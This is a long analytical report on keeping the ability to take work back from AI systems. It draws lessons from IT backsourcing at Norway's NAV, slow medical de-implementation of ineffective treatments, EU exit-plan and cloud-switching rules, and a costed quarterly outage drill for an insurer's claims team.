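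NAV had also kept people who understood what the software was for. Its experts in pensions and childcare benefits had written the requirements, and its technicians had kept the systems running. In four of the ten areas, staff thought they knew their systems well enough, and some thought they knew them better than the contractors did. These areas mainly lacked programmers. NAV then lost some of this advantage when many of its in-house advisers resigned because the reorganisation had left them without a clear role.

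Contractors' employees supplied much of the remaining knowledge. NAV didn't try to recruit them directly, but some applied for its advertised jobs, and it hired others as individual consultants to work in its own teams. Recruits sat beside the consultants and wrote code with them. This handover took two to six months, though some people said it took up to two years to become fully productive.

Other organisations took on their contractors' staff more directly, as JPMorgan Chase did. According to SCL's *Is Insourcing the New Outsourcing?*, General Motors planned to hire 10,000 IT professionals over three to five years. In 2012 it arranged for about 3,000 of them to come from Hewlett-Packard, where they already worked on General Motors' systems. In Britain, employment rules known as TUPE normally transfer a contractor's dedicated team to the customer automatically when work comes back in-house.

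The benefits at NAV are harder to measure. NAV mainly wanted to cut costs, but its total bill for IT staff barely changed between 2014 and 2021. It did get more work for that money, about 1,750 person-years in 2021 compared with 1,400 in 2014. Lassenius and colleagues put the fall in the cost of a person-year at 34%, but the fall calculated from these figures is only about 20%. Most teams also went from releasing new software four times a year to releasing it whenever it was ready. But NAV changed its working methods and technical platform during the same years, so it might have achieved some of this with contractors.

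### How far the comparison with AI holds

The comparison between contractors and AI is an inference from these cases. Lassenius and colleagues published their study in 2025 but held their interviews between 2019 and 2021, before organisations were delegating much work to language models.

An AI provider has no claims handlers who could transfer to the insurer, and its engineers have no experience of settling claims. After five years with an AI, the insurer therefore has to pay the full £2 million it expects to spend on bringing claims back in-house. If it had used a contractor with 34 handlers instead, it could have taken them on when the contract ended. It would then have paid only the £350,000 for new procedures and avoided the £1.65 million for hiring, training, teachers, licences and lost output.

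Outsourcing also moves jobs from one employer to another, so it doesn't necessarily reduce the number of people who can do them. NAV could advertise for programmers because thousands of other organisations in Norway employed them. An insurer couldn't recruit claims handlers this way if its whole industry had stopped training them.

The difference in running costs is probably more important. A contractor's fee covers wages, the contractor's profit and the cost of managing the contract. At NAV, an outside person-year cost two to three times as much as an internal one, so every post it filled itself saved money. But replacing the insurer's AI with people would add £1.7 million a year in salaries. High cost was the second most common reason for backsourcing in the review, but it would seldom be a reason to take work back from AI. So firms will probably return work from AI to people less often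 than local governments have taken services back from contractors.

In other ways, an AI system could be easier to leave than a contractor. It can record every claim it handled, every document it consulted and every payment it made, and its instructions must already be in writing for it to follow them. Contractors seldom provide such complete records. At NAV, contractors had written plenty of documentation, but most of the knowledge stayed with their staff, which made changing contractor expensive.

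NAV's experience also suggests that records alone aren't enough. Its recruits had the documentation but still needed months beside someone who knew the system. The insurer's AI would produce nearly 47,000 records a year at 900 settlements a week. A new handler could use these to look up what the AI had paid for a similar injury, but might not be able to tell whether the payment was right.

The AI could replace the experienced colleague for a while. It can answer a recruit's questions at any hour and comment on every claim the recruit settles. It also has no job to lose, whereas Molléri and colleagues found that contractors' staff sometimes shared their knowledge badly when they were unsure they would have a job afterwards. But the insurer would still need a few experienced handlers to check the AI's lessons for mistakes.

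This kind of handover also depends on the provider keeping the model available. OpenAI gives six months' notice for several of its models. That would cover the two to six months that NAV's handovers took, but not the two years that some of NAV's staff needed to become fully productive. The insurer could ask for a longer notice period when it signs the contract, but would have much less bargaining power after announcing that it was leaving.

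## Why medicine is slow to abandon practices that do not work

Doctors often keep giving a treatment for years after good trials have found that it does nothing or does harm. An organisation that takes work back from a contractor needs people who can do it, but a doctor who stops giving a useless treatment usually doesn't need to hire anyone, replace a vendor or relearn a skill. The delay shows that habit, money and belief can hold up a withdrawal even when it is technically easy.

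De-implementation is the deliberate reduction or abandonment of an established practice. Norton and Chambers (2020), in *Unpacking the complexities of de-implementing inappropriate health interventions*, divide it into four actions:

- removing a practice, which means stopping it entirely, as when a regulator takes a drug off the market;
- replacing it with something better, such as physiotherapy instead of opioids for back pain;
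- reducing how often or how intensively doctors use it, for instance by screening every five years instead of every three;
- restricting it to fewer patients, staff or places, for instance by screening only people at high risk.

Removing a treatment is much like ending a task delegated to AI, and reducing or restricting its use resembles narrowing the AI's authority. Nothing on the list corresponds to returning work to people, because people were already giving most of these treatments.

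Doctors have many practices to reconsider. *Towards understanding the de-adoption of low-value clinical practices* cites a review of ten years of articles in a leading medical journal. Of the original studies, 27% retested an established practice, and 40% of those found evidence against it. Surprising results are easier to publish, so the share of all medical practices that would fail such a test is probably below 40%.

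### Hormone therapy after 2002

In the 1990s more than a quarter of American women took hormones around or after menopause, according to OPB's *The FDA removes a long-standing warning from hormone-based menopause drugs* (2025). The pills relieve symptoms such as hot flushes, and many doctors also believed, based on observational studies, that they prevented heart disease. Pharmacies filled 58 million prescriptions in 1995 and 90 million in 1999, and the number then stayed level until mid-2002.

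In July 2002 the Women's Health Initiative, a large randomised trial, reported that pills combining oestrogen and progestin increased the risk of heart disease and other serious illnesses. *National use of postmenopausal hormone therapy* (2004) found that prescriptions for Prempro, the main combined pill, were 66% lower in the first half of 2003 than in the same months of 2002. Prescriptions for Premarin, which contains only oestrogen, fell by 33%, although the July results concerned the combined pill. The comparison had no control group, but the change was so abrupt that the trial is by far the most likely cause.

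Hormone use kept falling long after the news had faded. *Menopausal Hormone Therapy Use Among Postmenopausal Women* (Yang and Toriola, 2024) analysed national surveys in which interviewers usually saw the medicine containers. The share of postmenopausal women taking hormones fell from 29.5% in 2001–2002 to 16.2% two years later, and to 4.7% by 2017–2020.

The trial gave doctors good reason to restrict hormone therapy, and a federal panel of experts still advised in 2022 against taking hormones to prevent chronic disease. But doctors came close to abandoning the therapy altogether, and many now think the decline went too far. The risks depend on a woman's age and on how soon after menopause she starts, but prescriptions also fell among younger women with symptoms. JoAnn Manson, a Harvard doctor who helped lead the trial, told OPB that the warning on the packets "scares everyone away". The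 US drug regulator, the FDA, began removing most of that warning in November 2025. It says only about 2 million American women aged 46 to 65 received a prescription in 2020, out of some 41 million of roughly that age.

### Blood sugar in intensive care

Critically ill patients often have high blood sugar, and those who do are more likely to die. In 2001 a trial of 1,548 patients in one surgical intensive care unit in Belgium found that using insulin to keep blood sugar between 80 and 110 mg/dL, roughly the normal range, reduced deaths. Professional bodies soon recommended this "tight control", according to *Intensive glucose control in critically ill adults*. *Quantity Over Quality* describes how an American programme for improving surgery made strict glucose control a measure of hospital quality, and how hospitals began to apply it to other patients too.

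In 2009 a much larger trial called NICE-SUGAR found the opposite. Of its roughly 6,000 patients, 27.5% of those under tight control died, compared with 24.9% of the others, as *The Emperor Has No Clothes?* reports. That is about one extra death for every 38 patients treated.

*Effect of Published Scientific Evidence on Glycemic Control* (Niven, Rubenfeld and colleagues, 2015) examined whether American hospitals had responded, using the records of 353,464 patients in 113 intensive care units from 2001 to 2012 to compare trends before and after each trial. At the start, 17.2% of patients had blood sugar in the tight range. After the Belgian trial that share grew by 1.7% a quarter, which would have brought it to about 28% by early 2009 if the growth compounded. After NICE-SUGAR the share did not change. Abnormally low blood sugar, the main danger of giving too much insulin, immediately became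 22% less common but fell no further.

Niven and colleagues used each patient's most extreme reading on the first day, which is an imperfect measure of the doctors' targets. Some doctors may have relaxed their targets just enough to avoid the lowest readings. But if most hospitals had given up tight control, the share of patients in the tight range should have fallen.

*Glycaemic control in Australia and New Zealand* found that intensive care units there had never adopted tight control, despite the recommendations. They therefore had little to give up. After the NICE-SUGAR trial they loosened their control slightly, and the units that had taken part loosened it most. A commentary on the American results, summarised in ACP's *ICUs were faster to adopt tight glycemic control than to deadopt it* (2015), advised doctors to adopt new practices gradually and, where possible, wait for several good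 studies.

### An operation that did no better than a sham

The meniscus, a pad of cartilage that cushions the knee, often tears with wear in middle age, and surgeons commonly trim the torn part through small cuts. In a Finnish trial called FIDELITY, 146 patients with such tears had either this operation or a sham in which the surgeon trimmed nothing. The first results, in 2013, showed no benefit from the real operation. HealthDay's *Partial meniscectomy for degenerative tear shows no benefit at 10 years* (2026) reports that there was still none after ten years. Arthritis had progressed in 81% of the patients who had the real operation and 70% of those who had the sham. About eight people in the first group (12%) and three in the second (4%) had gone on to have a knee replacement or an operation to realign the leg, a difference that chance could explain.

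Finnish surgeons largely gave up the operation. In *Evaluation of the changes in incidence and patient age of knee arthroscopy*, Ponkilainen, Uimonen and colleagues (2023) used a national register to count keyhole operations for arthritis and torn menisci, and found that the rate fell by 74%, from 413 per 100,000 adults in 2007 to 106 in 2018. The decline began about four years after an American trial found that a related operation did not help arthritis, and became much faster after FIDELITY. Ponkilainen and colleagues point out that FIDELITY, as a Finnish trial, got more attention in the Finnish press, and that insurers then stopped paying for surgery on worn menisci.

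Some Finnish surgeons may have got round the insurers by recording worn menisci as injuries. The typical age of patients with recorded injuries rose from 41 to 46, as it would if surgeons were relabelling wear in older patients. But operations for recorded injuries also fell by more than half after 2011, so relabelling can't explain most of the decline.

Other countries cut back at different speeds. Norwegian surgeons trimmed 72% fewer menisci in 2020 than in 2010, according to *Arthroscopic meniscal surgery in Norway from 2010 to 2020*. In the United States, KFF Health News' *Knee Pain?* reports a fall from 169,000 operations in 2014 to 91,000 in 2024 under traditional Medicare. Those figures exclude private Medicare plans, which now cover more than half of people on Medicare, so some of the fall may come from patients switching to those plans. Among Americans with commercial insurance,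 the number fell by only about 4% a year. Dutch surgeons were still doing about 20,000 operations a year on people over 40, despite guidelines against surgery as a first treatment (*The value of reducing arthroscopic partial meniscectomy*).

British knee surgeons accepted the ten-year results but left their guidance unchanged. Their association, BASK (2026), had already advised trying physiotherapy first. It still thinks the operation can help people with a loose flap of cartilage that makes the knee catch, if three to six months of physiotherapy has failed. It also points out that FIDELITY excluded people with injuries or locked knees. These are fair limits on what the trial can show, but surgeons judge which patients are exceptions, and a surgeon who believes in the operation may find many.

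A Finnish trial of shoulder surgery helps explain why surgeons believe in operations that don't work. *Arthroscopic subacromial decompression versus placebo surgery for subacromial pain syndrome* (Kanto, Bäck and colleagues, 2025) reports on patients followed for ten years after surgeons either shaved bone from the shoulder or only looked inside it. On a 100-point scale, pain on moving the arm fell by 57 points after the real operation and 55 after the placebo. A surgeon who does only the real operation sees nearly everybody get much better and can't tell that they would have improved anyway. English surgeons still perform nearly 30,000 of these operations a year.

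### What separates fast from slow

| Practice | Evidence against it | Change in use | Who could stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined hormone pills, US | A trial in 2002 that found harm | Down 66% within a year | Each patient, or her doctor |
| Tight blood sugar control, US | A trial in 2009 that found harm | None in nearly four years | Intensive care staff |
| Keyhole knee surgery, Finland | Trials in 2002, 2008 and 2013 that found no benefit | Down 74% in 11 years | Surgeons, patients and insurers |
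| Meniscus surgery, traditional Medicare | The same trials | Down 46% in ten years | Surgeons, patients and Medicare |

The strength of the evidence doesn't explain these differences. Large trials found that both hormone pills and tight blood sugar control did harm, but only the use of the pills fell quickly. A woman who read about the trial could stop taking her pills on her own. An intensive care patient is often unconscious and has probably never heard of a blood sugar target, and the staff follow a written protocol that somebody has to rewrite. Healthy women were also taking hormones partly to prevent disease, so news that the pills could cause it removed one of their main reasons for taking them.

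Money helps explain why surgeons keep doing operations that don't work. Medicare allows between $2,159 and $3,875 on average for the knee operation, depending on where it takes place, and commercial insurers pay more than twice that. But intensive care doctors don't obviously earn more by giving extra insulin, so money can't be the whole explanation. Experts from three countries interviewed for *Key Factors that Promote Low-Value Care* also blamed drug and device makers, biased evidence, fear of lawsuits and a culture in which more treatment seems better.

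Doctors may also fear that stopping is dangerous. *International survey of De-implementation of initiating parenteral nutrition early* reports that worries about safety made some units reluctant to delay feeding critically ill children through a vein, even after a trial had shown that early feeding did harm. A doctor who follows the usual practice is unlikely to be blamed if the patient dies, and Norton and Chambers note that a doctor who has been blamed for withholding care will be reluctant to do it again.

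Many doctors started tight control because of a trial of 1,548 patients at one hospital, but they did not stop after a trial about four times as large. This resembles the hysteresis that economists describe in firms' decisions.

### Campaigns, defaults and payment

The best-known attempt to get doctors to abandon ineffective practices faster is Choosing Wisely, which the American Board of Internal Medicine's foundation began in 2012. It asked medical specialty societies to list tests and treatments that their members should use less. The idea spread to more than 30 countries, though the American campaign has since ended.

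*Trends in Low-Value Health Service Use and Spending* (Mafi, Reid and colleagues, 2021) measured 32 wasteful services among 21 million older Americans on traditional Medicare. Between 2014 and 2018, the share of patients who received at least one of them fell from 36.3% to 33.6%, and the number of services per 1,000 patients fell from 678 to 633. Unnecessary laboratory tests before minor surgery fell by 48 per 1,000, more than the entire net decline of 45. Opioid prescriptions for new back pain rose from 154 to 182. The study had no control group and began two years into the Choosing Wisely campaign, so it can't show what would have happened without the campaign, but it does show that any effect on the total was small.

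Medical societies' lists of low-value care may have been part of the problem. BenefitsPRO's *Reducing low value care awareness education efforts need to evolve* (2021) reports on a study of 626 recommendations, which found that most of the listed services did not affect the income of the society that named them. Levinson and Leis's *Improving healthcare value* (2022) says the lists emphasised "easy wins" and missed the largest sources of waste.

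A review of 131 studies found that 65% of active efforts to apply the Choosing Wisely recommendations reduced overuse, a better record than publicity alone, according to the ABIM Foundation's *Health Systems are using Choosing Wisely® Recommendations*. However, the foundation ran the campaign, and only 17% of the studies had a control group. *A tailored intervention does not reduce low value MRI’s and arthroscopies*, a Dutch study, found no reduction from the intervention after accounting for a decline that was already under way. Without a comparison, researchers might have attributed that decline to the intervention.

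Audit and feedback means showing doctors how their decisions compare with a standard or with their colleagues' decisions. A Swiss hospital that combined it with teaching for junior doctors significantly reduced low-value care (*Implementing a Multifaceted Intervention among Internal Medicine Residents*). In 2012 Noah Ivers and colleagues reviewed 140 trials of audit and feedback, covering both good practices to adopt and bad ones to drop, and found that the typical improvement was modest, at about four percentage points.

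Changing the default can do more, because it acts directly on habit. Norton and Chambers suggest removing an unnecessary test from the standard set of orders doctors see on screen, or requiring written permission for it. For patients receiving radiotherapy only to relieve symptoms, researchers at the University of Pennsylvania made "no daily scan" the default, which doctors could override. The share of patients who got daily scans fell from about two thirds to about one third. Other changes to electronic records have had mixed results. *The role of electronic health records systems in de-implementing low-value care* reports good results in three of six studies of new note templates, but in only one of six studies of messaging tools. Most projects also combined several methods, so it is hard to tell which worked.

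Stopping payment is a blunter method. Finnish insurers stopped paying for surgery on worn menisci, and Australia withdrew public funding in 2011 for injecting cement into broken vertebrae, two years after trials found it no better than a sham procedure (*Unwarranted regional variation in vertebroplasty and kyphoplasty in Switzerland*). In both cases, the effect of the money can't be separated from that of the trials. American use of the cement procedures also fell steeply after the trials. Ong, Beall and colleagues (2017), in *Were VCF patients at higher risk of mortality*, argue that this decline led to more deaths, because patients who had the procedures lived longer than those who didn't. But doctors may have chosen healthier patients for the procedures, the same kind of error that made hormone pills look good for the heart.

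### Withdrawing clinical algorithms

Medicine has already replaced at least one widely used algorithm. American laboratories used to estimate kidney function with a formula that gave Black patients a healthier score than other patients with the same blood test result. In 2021 two national kidney organisations recommended a formula that ignores race. Once a laboratory updated its software, every doctor who ordered the test got the new result, so nobody had to persuade doctors one by one. Correcting the old formula's effects took more work, because it had delayed when some Black patients joined the queue for a transplant. By early 2024 hospitals had given more than 14,000 of them credit for lost waiting time.

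Recent work on medical AI mainly advises planning for withdrawal. *Public Health Responsible AI Capability (PH-RAIC) Framework* (2026) recommends that health agencies decide beforehand which results would make them suspend a system. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* recommends writing down criteria for suspension before an AI influences treatment, and *Collaborative and Cooperative Hospital “In-House” Medical Device Development and Implementation* treats eventual decommissioning as part of deployment. None of these papers measures how quickly a hospital gave up an AI system its staff relied on.

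### Lessons for delegated authority

Any lesson for AI from hormone pills and knee surgery is an inference. A central AI system is easier to withdraw in one respect, because a manager can stop it with one decision, whereas thousands of surgeons each had to change their minds. The comparison is closer where employees use chatbots on their own initiative, as many doctors do.

Evidence that an AI does a job badly will seldom be enough by itself to get the job returned to people. Suppose an audit finds that the insurer's AI underpays back injuries. The claims managers could reply that the audit sampled unusual claims, much as the knee surgeons replied that FIDELITY had left out some of their patients, and the managers might be right. They could also point out that most claimants seem satisfied, but most claims are routine, and those claimants might have been just as satisfied with a human handler's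 decision. The managers would need a comparison group to know, as the shoulder surgeons did. Even after deciding to return the work to people, they would face nine months of hiring and training, a delay the surgeons did not have.

Doctors probably give up a practice more easily when they have a replacement. A surgeon who can offer physiotherapy doesn't have to send a patient in pain away with nothing. But a replacement isn't essential, since millions of women stopped hormone therapy and use of the alternatives rose only slightly. *Re-conceptualizing implementation outcomes of health innovations as modes or attributes* calls giving up a practice for a replacement "substitution" and giving it up without one "disenchantment". An insurer can't stop using AI on most of its claims without a replacement, so if it loses faith in its AI, it will usually switch to another vendor's, and people will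 be no closer to doing the work.

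## Rules and routines that keep withdrawal possible

Most of the losses that slow the return of work to people cost less to prevent than to repair. The insurer could keep a few people in practice, or have its contract require the vendor to help it leave, for a small part of the £2 million that a return would cost in the fifth year. But it has to do this while the AI is working well, which is when managers see the least reason to do it.

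### Regular practice

Airlines have pilots fly by hand some of the time so that they don't forget how. *Flightpath Management* (2022), guidance from the US aviation regulator, the FAA, recommends procedures and training for manual flying, managing automation and monitoring the aircraft. Werfelman's *New Guidance for Flight Path Management* (2022) reported that a draft of the guidance suggested more opportunities for manual flying. The FAA lists the guidance as active, but it is not binding. The binding US rules cover training and require airline pilots to practise certain manoeuvres by hand in a simulator.

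Flying an approach by hand in clear weather costs an airline almost nothing, while simulator sessions take pilots off paying flights. The evidence that practice helps is indirect. The pilots Casner and colleagues tested had kept their hand-eye skills better than their mental ones, so an airline that only has pilots fly by hand may be training the skill that least needs practice.

The US Naval Academy stopped teaching celestial navigation (finding a ship's position from the sun and stars) in the late 1990s because satellite navigation was easier and far more accurate. It began teaching the basics again in 2015, out of concern that an enemy could jam or hack the satellite signals. The US Merchant Marine Academy had never stopped teaching the subject and helped the Navy plan its lessons. An industry might likewise preserve a skill cheaply by keeping one good course running, even if most firms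 sent nobody to it for years. The return of the lessons doesn't show how well the Navy's graduates could navigate this way in a war.

Tomašev and colleagues suggest building practice into delegation. Their system would occasionally give people tasks that an AI could do more efficiently, purely to maintain their skills. For junior staff, it would track what each person can do and pick tasks slightly beyond that, with the AI supplying templates at first and gradually removing them. They prefer this to having juniors watch an AI work. They also suggest making experts write out their reasons for a judgement, or imagine beforehand how it could go wrong.

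They propose this but report no trial of it. The nearest support comes from simulations by Park, Kim and Han, in which making the AI unavailable a quarter of the time left people more capable.

Handling 25 extra claims a week would take the insurer 40 hours, so it would need one more handler at £50,000 a year. It should choose the claims at random. It should also fix the number in advance, because a manager with a budget to meet would be tempted to cut it to zero. The randomly chosen claims would also give the insurer 1,300 recent human decisions a year. It could use them to check whether its AI underpays, or to test a new vendor's system without relying on the old system's output. These uses might justify the salary even if the insurer never took any work back.

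### Exit plans in finance

Practice helps little if the AI's provider cuts off the service before the insurer is ready. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since 17 January 2025 (PwC Legal, 2026), addresses this for banks, insurers and other financial firms.

The EU's *DORA regulation* (2022) requires firms to have an exit strategy for any technology service that supports a critical or important function. A firm must be able to leave its supplier without disrupting its business, breaking other rules or giving customers worse service. It must write down, test and periodically review a plan for moving the service and its data to another supplier or bringing them in-house. DORA doesn't single out AI here, but its definition of technology services seems broad enough to include a model reached over the internet.

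Contracts for these services must also oblige the supplier to keep working for an "adequate transition period" while the customer moves, according to the text published by the Council of the EU. The period should suit the complexity of the service, but the law sets no number of months. NAV, the Norwegian welfare agency, used similar contract terms to take over its systems in an orderly way. Before signing, an insurer that needs nine months to train handlers should ask for a transition period at least that long.

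A plan to move to another vendor can satisfy the law, so an insurer could comply without employing anyone who can settle a claim. A transition clause binds only the supplier, so it would not have kept Fable running for Anthropic's customers when the US government ordered the company to restrict the model in June 2026.

The European Central Bank (ECB) asks the large banks it supervises how easily they could leave their suppliers. The ECB's *Outsourcing trends in the banking sector* (2025) reports that 82% of the critical functions banks had outsourced were difficult or impossible to move to another supplier. Of those, 95% were also difficult or impossible to bring back in-house. Both options were therefore difficult or impossible for about 78% of the critical functions banks had outsourced. The figures are from the end of 2023, before the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) applied,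 so they provide a baseline for judging the law's effect.

Later evidence is discouraging but less specific. *ECB finds cyber and ICT weaknesses at most EU banks* (Walker, 2026) reports that the ECB's latest annual review found weaknesses in cybersecurity and technology at 92% of banks, but the review covers much more than exit plans. Financial firms also reported 3,386 major technology incidents in 2025, 29% of which began with an outside supplier (*Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows*, 2026). An exit plan would have been irrelevant to most of the incidents that began elsewhere, and a supplier's outage may well be over before a customer could finish moving.

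Regulators are still extending the regime. In October the EU's banking regulator issued guidelines for large banks on coping with the loss of an important supplier (Hodge, *EU banking regulator issues new TPRM guidelines for large banks, FS firms*, 2026). European authorities have also named 19 technology suppliers as critical, which puts them under direct oversight. At a conference in Paris on 2 December, officials indicated that specialist AI developers would probably join them (Business Quarter, *European regulators consider direct AI supervision*, 2026). PYMNTS's *AI Providers Could Face Direct EU Financial Oversight* (2026) attributes this likely expansion to banks' growing dependence on AI. Regulators could then ask an AI company questions that a single insurer has too little bargaining power to ask.

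### Leaving a cloud provider

Since 12 September 2025, the EU's Data Act has limited the obstacles that cloud providers can put in the way of customers in any industry who want to leave. A provider can't demand more than two months' notice. It then normally has 30 days to complete the move, or up to seven months if it can show that 30 days is technically unfeasible. It must let customers take their data with them. Until 12 January 2027 it can charge no more than the move costs it, and from that date it can't charge at all.

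The insurer could use these rules to recover its claims files and a record of what the AI paid. It couldn't demand the vendor's own model, because the Act protects providers' trade secrets, and it probably couldn't take a version fine-tuned on the insurer's claims either. Without that version, the new vendor's system would have to learn the insurer's preferences again.

The Data Act's deadlines stop a provider from delaying a customer's exit, which mainly helps customers switching to another provider. An insurer returning work to people has more reason to worry that its provider will end the service too soon, so DORA's transition period is more useful to it. It is too early to tell whether customers switch more often under these rules.

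### A second vendor

An organisation can also prepare for replacement by using two AI vendors from the start. The ECB recommends considering several providers for critical cloud services, according to PayTechLaw's *ECB Guide on Cloud Outsourcing*. A&O Shearman's *ECB publishes final guide on outsourcing cloud services* (2025) notes that this advice isn't legally binding. DORA only requires firms to weigh the costs and benefits of using different suppliers.

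The insurer might give a second vendor 100 of the 900 claims its AI settles each week. The second vendor's system would then already be connected to the payment software, and the insurer could continuously compare the two systems. If the first vendor failed, the second would have to go from 100 claims a week to 900 overnight, so the contract should guarantee that capacity. The insurer would pay for a second installation and for staff to maintain two sets of instructions.

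The evidence for using more than one vendor comes from cases rather than trials. Lockheed Martin expected little trouble from dropping Claude because it didn't depend on one vendor, whereas the Pentagon took 220 days. But two vendors may share a weakness. Tomašev and colleagues warn that if many agents rely on the same few underlying models, a fault in one can spread widely. The ECB found that banks' critical contracts had four subcontractors on average, and that half the money went to 30 suppliers.

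A shared supplier makes it much more likely that both vendors will fail at once. If each vendor is down for one day a year and their failures are unrelated, both will be down on the same day about once in 365 years. If one outage in ten starts at a cloud host they both use, the insurer will lose both about once in ten years. The insurer should therefore ask each vendor whose model and data centres the vendor uses. Even unrelated vendors would not keep the insurer's handlers practised at doing the work themselves.

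### A duty to stop

The EU AI Act will require many high-risk systems to have a way to stop them, but someone still has to decide when to use it. A 2025 memorandum from the White House Office of Management and Budget, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21), sets out when US federal agencies must stop using "high-impact" AI. This is AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such a system before using it, assess its impact, monitor it, train its operators and offer people an appeal. If a use doesn't meet these minimum standards, the agency must "safely discontinue" it.

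This rule addresses managers' reluctance to stop a system that appears to work. Its main drawback is the paperwork and testing each system requires. The rule doesn't require agencies to keep staff who could take over, so an agency can stop a system lawfully and still be unable to do the work itself.

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to comply. FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done, and some did not reply (*AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*). The Labor Department said it had paused or ended every use that fell short. The Department of Veterans Affairs completed the required entries for 90 high-impact uses and retired four others or moved them back to an earlier stage. The Environmental Protection Agency and the Energy Department reclassified some uses as not high-impact, which exempted them. Five large departments, including Justice and Homeland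 Security, had published no update.

The duty therefore ended some uses, but it is unclear how much anyone depended on them. Agencies can also legally avoid the duty. The memorandum excludes national security systems, so it wouldn't have governed Claude on the Pentagon's classified networks. An agency's chief AI officer can also waive a requirement that would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". That exception is most likely to apply to a system the agency can't do without, so dependence can be the legal reason for keeping it. The officer must reconsider each waiver every year and report it to the budget office.

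M-25-21 remains in force, but agencies have since gained more ways to avoid it. In August the federal personnel office advised that most uses of AI in hiring, including support for evaluating applicants, generally aren't high-impact if an official independently reviews the result (Alder, 2026, *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use*). Under a Homeland Security directive that took effect in September, the department's chief AI officer can waive any of the directive's requirements, including its bans on particular uses. *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (Wilkinson, 2026) quotes a critic: "A rule that comes with its own off switch is not a rule." Waivers must still be consistent with the law and government-wide policy.

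### Outage drills

An exit plan or manual may have gaps that appear only when somebody tries to use it. Netflix wrote a program, Chaos Monkey, that shuts down the company's servers at random during working hours, when engineers are there to respond. Google has held regular exercises since 2006 in which staff respond to an imaginary disaster, such as the loss of a data centre. The EU's *RTS on ICT risk management framework* (2024), a set of detailed rules under DORA, requires financial firms to test whether they could keep critical functions going in a disruption.

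Drills reveal broken links and missing passwords on a day the organisation has chosen, whereas hospitals forced back to paper by cyberattacks could not choose when it happened. Drills take staff time and cause some disruption. But in most technology drills another machine takes over, so a company can pass them all without learning whether its people could do the work.

### A quarterly test for the insurer

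The insurer that once had 40 handlers could test its people by switching the AI off for one working day every quarter. About 200 claims arrive on an ordinary day, and the 6 remaining handlers can settle 30 of them. Suppose 6 of the 34 who left the team took other jobs in the company and agreed to act as a reserve, each settling claims for one day a month. Together, the 12 could settle 60 claims in a day. They would settle the 60 most urgent, such as those from families whose homes have flooded, and leave the other 140 until the AI is back on.

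Staff shouldn't know the date of the drill, or managers will arrange overtime and reserve staff will reread the manual the night before. On the morning of the drill, the insurer revokes the AI's login to the payment software. The AI can keep calculating what it would have paid, for comparison, but nobody sees its figures until the day is over. Staff can't use other AI tools, and somebody has to check this, because many participants in Shen and Tamkin's pilot study used AI despite a ban.

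The insurer records three things:

- **Backlog.** This is the number of the day's claims still waiting when the office closes.
- **Error rate.** An auditor who doesn't know who settled each claim counts the wrong settlements.
- **Hours to normal service.** This is the time from switching the AI off until people are settling urgent claims at the planned rate of seven or eight an hour. Timing the recovery after the AI comes back would be misleading, since the AI might clear the whole queue overnight however badly the people had done.

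| Measure | The fallback works | The fallback has become nominal |
|---|---|---|
| Backlog | 155 claims or fewer | 170 or more |
| Error rate over four tests | Close to the handlers' 5% before the AI arrived | 10% or more |
| Hours to normal service | Two or fewer | People don't reach the planned rate that day |

The limit of 155 allows for two hours lost to forgotten passwords and old phone numbers. At 170, the insurer has done no better than its 6 handlers would have alone, so the reserve has made no difference.

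A single test gives only a rough estimate of the error rate. If the auditor finds 3 mistakes in 60 claims, the true rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 14%. Twelve mistakes in 240 claims over a year would narrow that range to between 3% and 9%, which is enough to notice if the rate has doubled. The other two measures can be judged sooner, though a storm or a flu outbreak could distort the results on any one day. After two nominal results in a row, the insurer should give the reserve more practice and stop cutting experienced staff.

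Managers might also cancel the test because they think the business couldn't survive a day without the AI. That would be the clearest sign that the fallback now existed in name only, and the insurer should record the cancellation as a failure.

Even after a pass, the insurer could not return all the work to people at once, because at 60 claims a day, 2,800 would be waiting after four weeks. But it would have 12 people who could handle emergencies and teach recruits, which should shorten the nine months and save much of the £215,000 for borrowing teachers. Nobody knows whether one day's practice a month is enough to preserve this skill, but the insurer would find out from the results within a year or two.

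### Who pays for spare capacity

The usual objection is that idle capacity is expensive and competitors won't pay for it. Keeping all 34 handlers in case the AI fails would add about £3.30 to the price of each policy, and a rival without them could charge less. Public bodies face the same pressure from their budgets. Will (2026) reports in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts* that in October an official at the US Agriculture Department called keeping a person involved in AI tasks "untenable" because the department no longer had the resources. He would instead give agents minimal permissions and monitor them continuously. That may limit the damage an agent can do, but it doesn't preserve anyone's ability to replace it.

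The objection is strong against keeping every handler but much weaker against the quarterly test. Six reserve staff would each spend 16 days a year on practice and tests, which would cost about £22,000 in pay. Auditing 240 claims at an hour each would add about £7,000, bringing the total to less than 6p a policy. Around 560 of 52,000 customers a year would wait an extra day for a settlement.

Even so, a cost with no visible benefit is easy to cut. Aviation and banking rules make every firm bear some of the cost, so that none gains by avoiding it. Every US airline has to pay for its pilots' simulator training. Some European banks used to hire people to attack their systems as a voluntary test. DORA now requires certain banks to run such tests every three years, and about 80 banking groups have been told to do so, according to Eurofi's *Cyber and digital operational resilience* (2026). Tomašev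 and colleagues want similar "safety floors" for AI agents, because competition would otherwise reward those that skip expensive checks.

European rules already require insurers to hold enough capital to survive losses expected only once in 200 years, even though most years bring no unusual claims for it to cover. A regulator could similarly require them to maintain the ability to settle urgent claims without AI. Requiring them to pass a test of this ability would be better than requiring a minimum number of staff, because staff can forget how to do the work.

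Such a rule wouldn't reach competitors outside the regulator's jurisdiction. The weaknesses the ECB found at 92% of banks also show that a regulated industry can still be badly prepared. Aviation has the advantage that crashes are public and lead to investigations, whereas an insurer's lost skill may harm nobody until its AI stops. Insurance regulators would therefore probably have to impose the test before any disaster showed it was needed.
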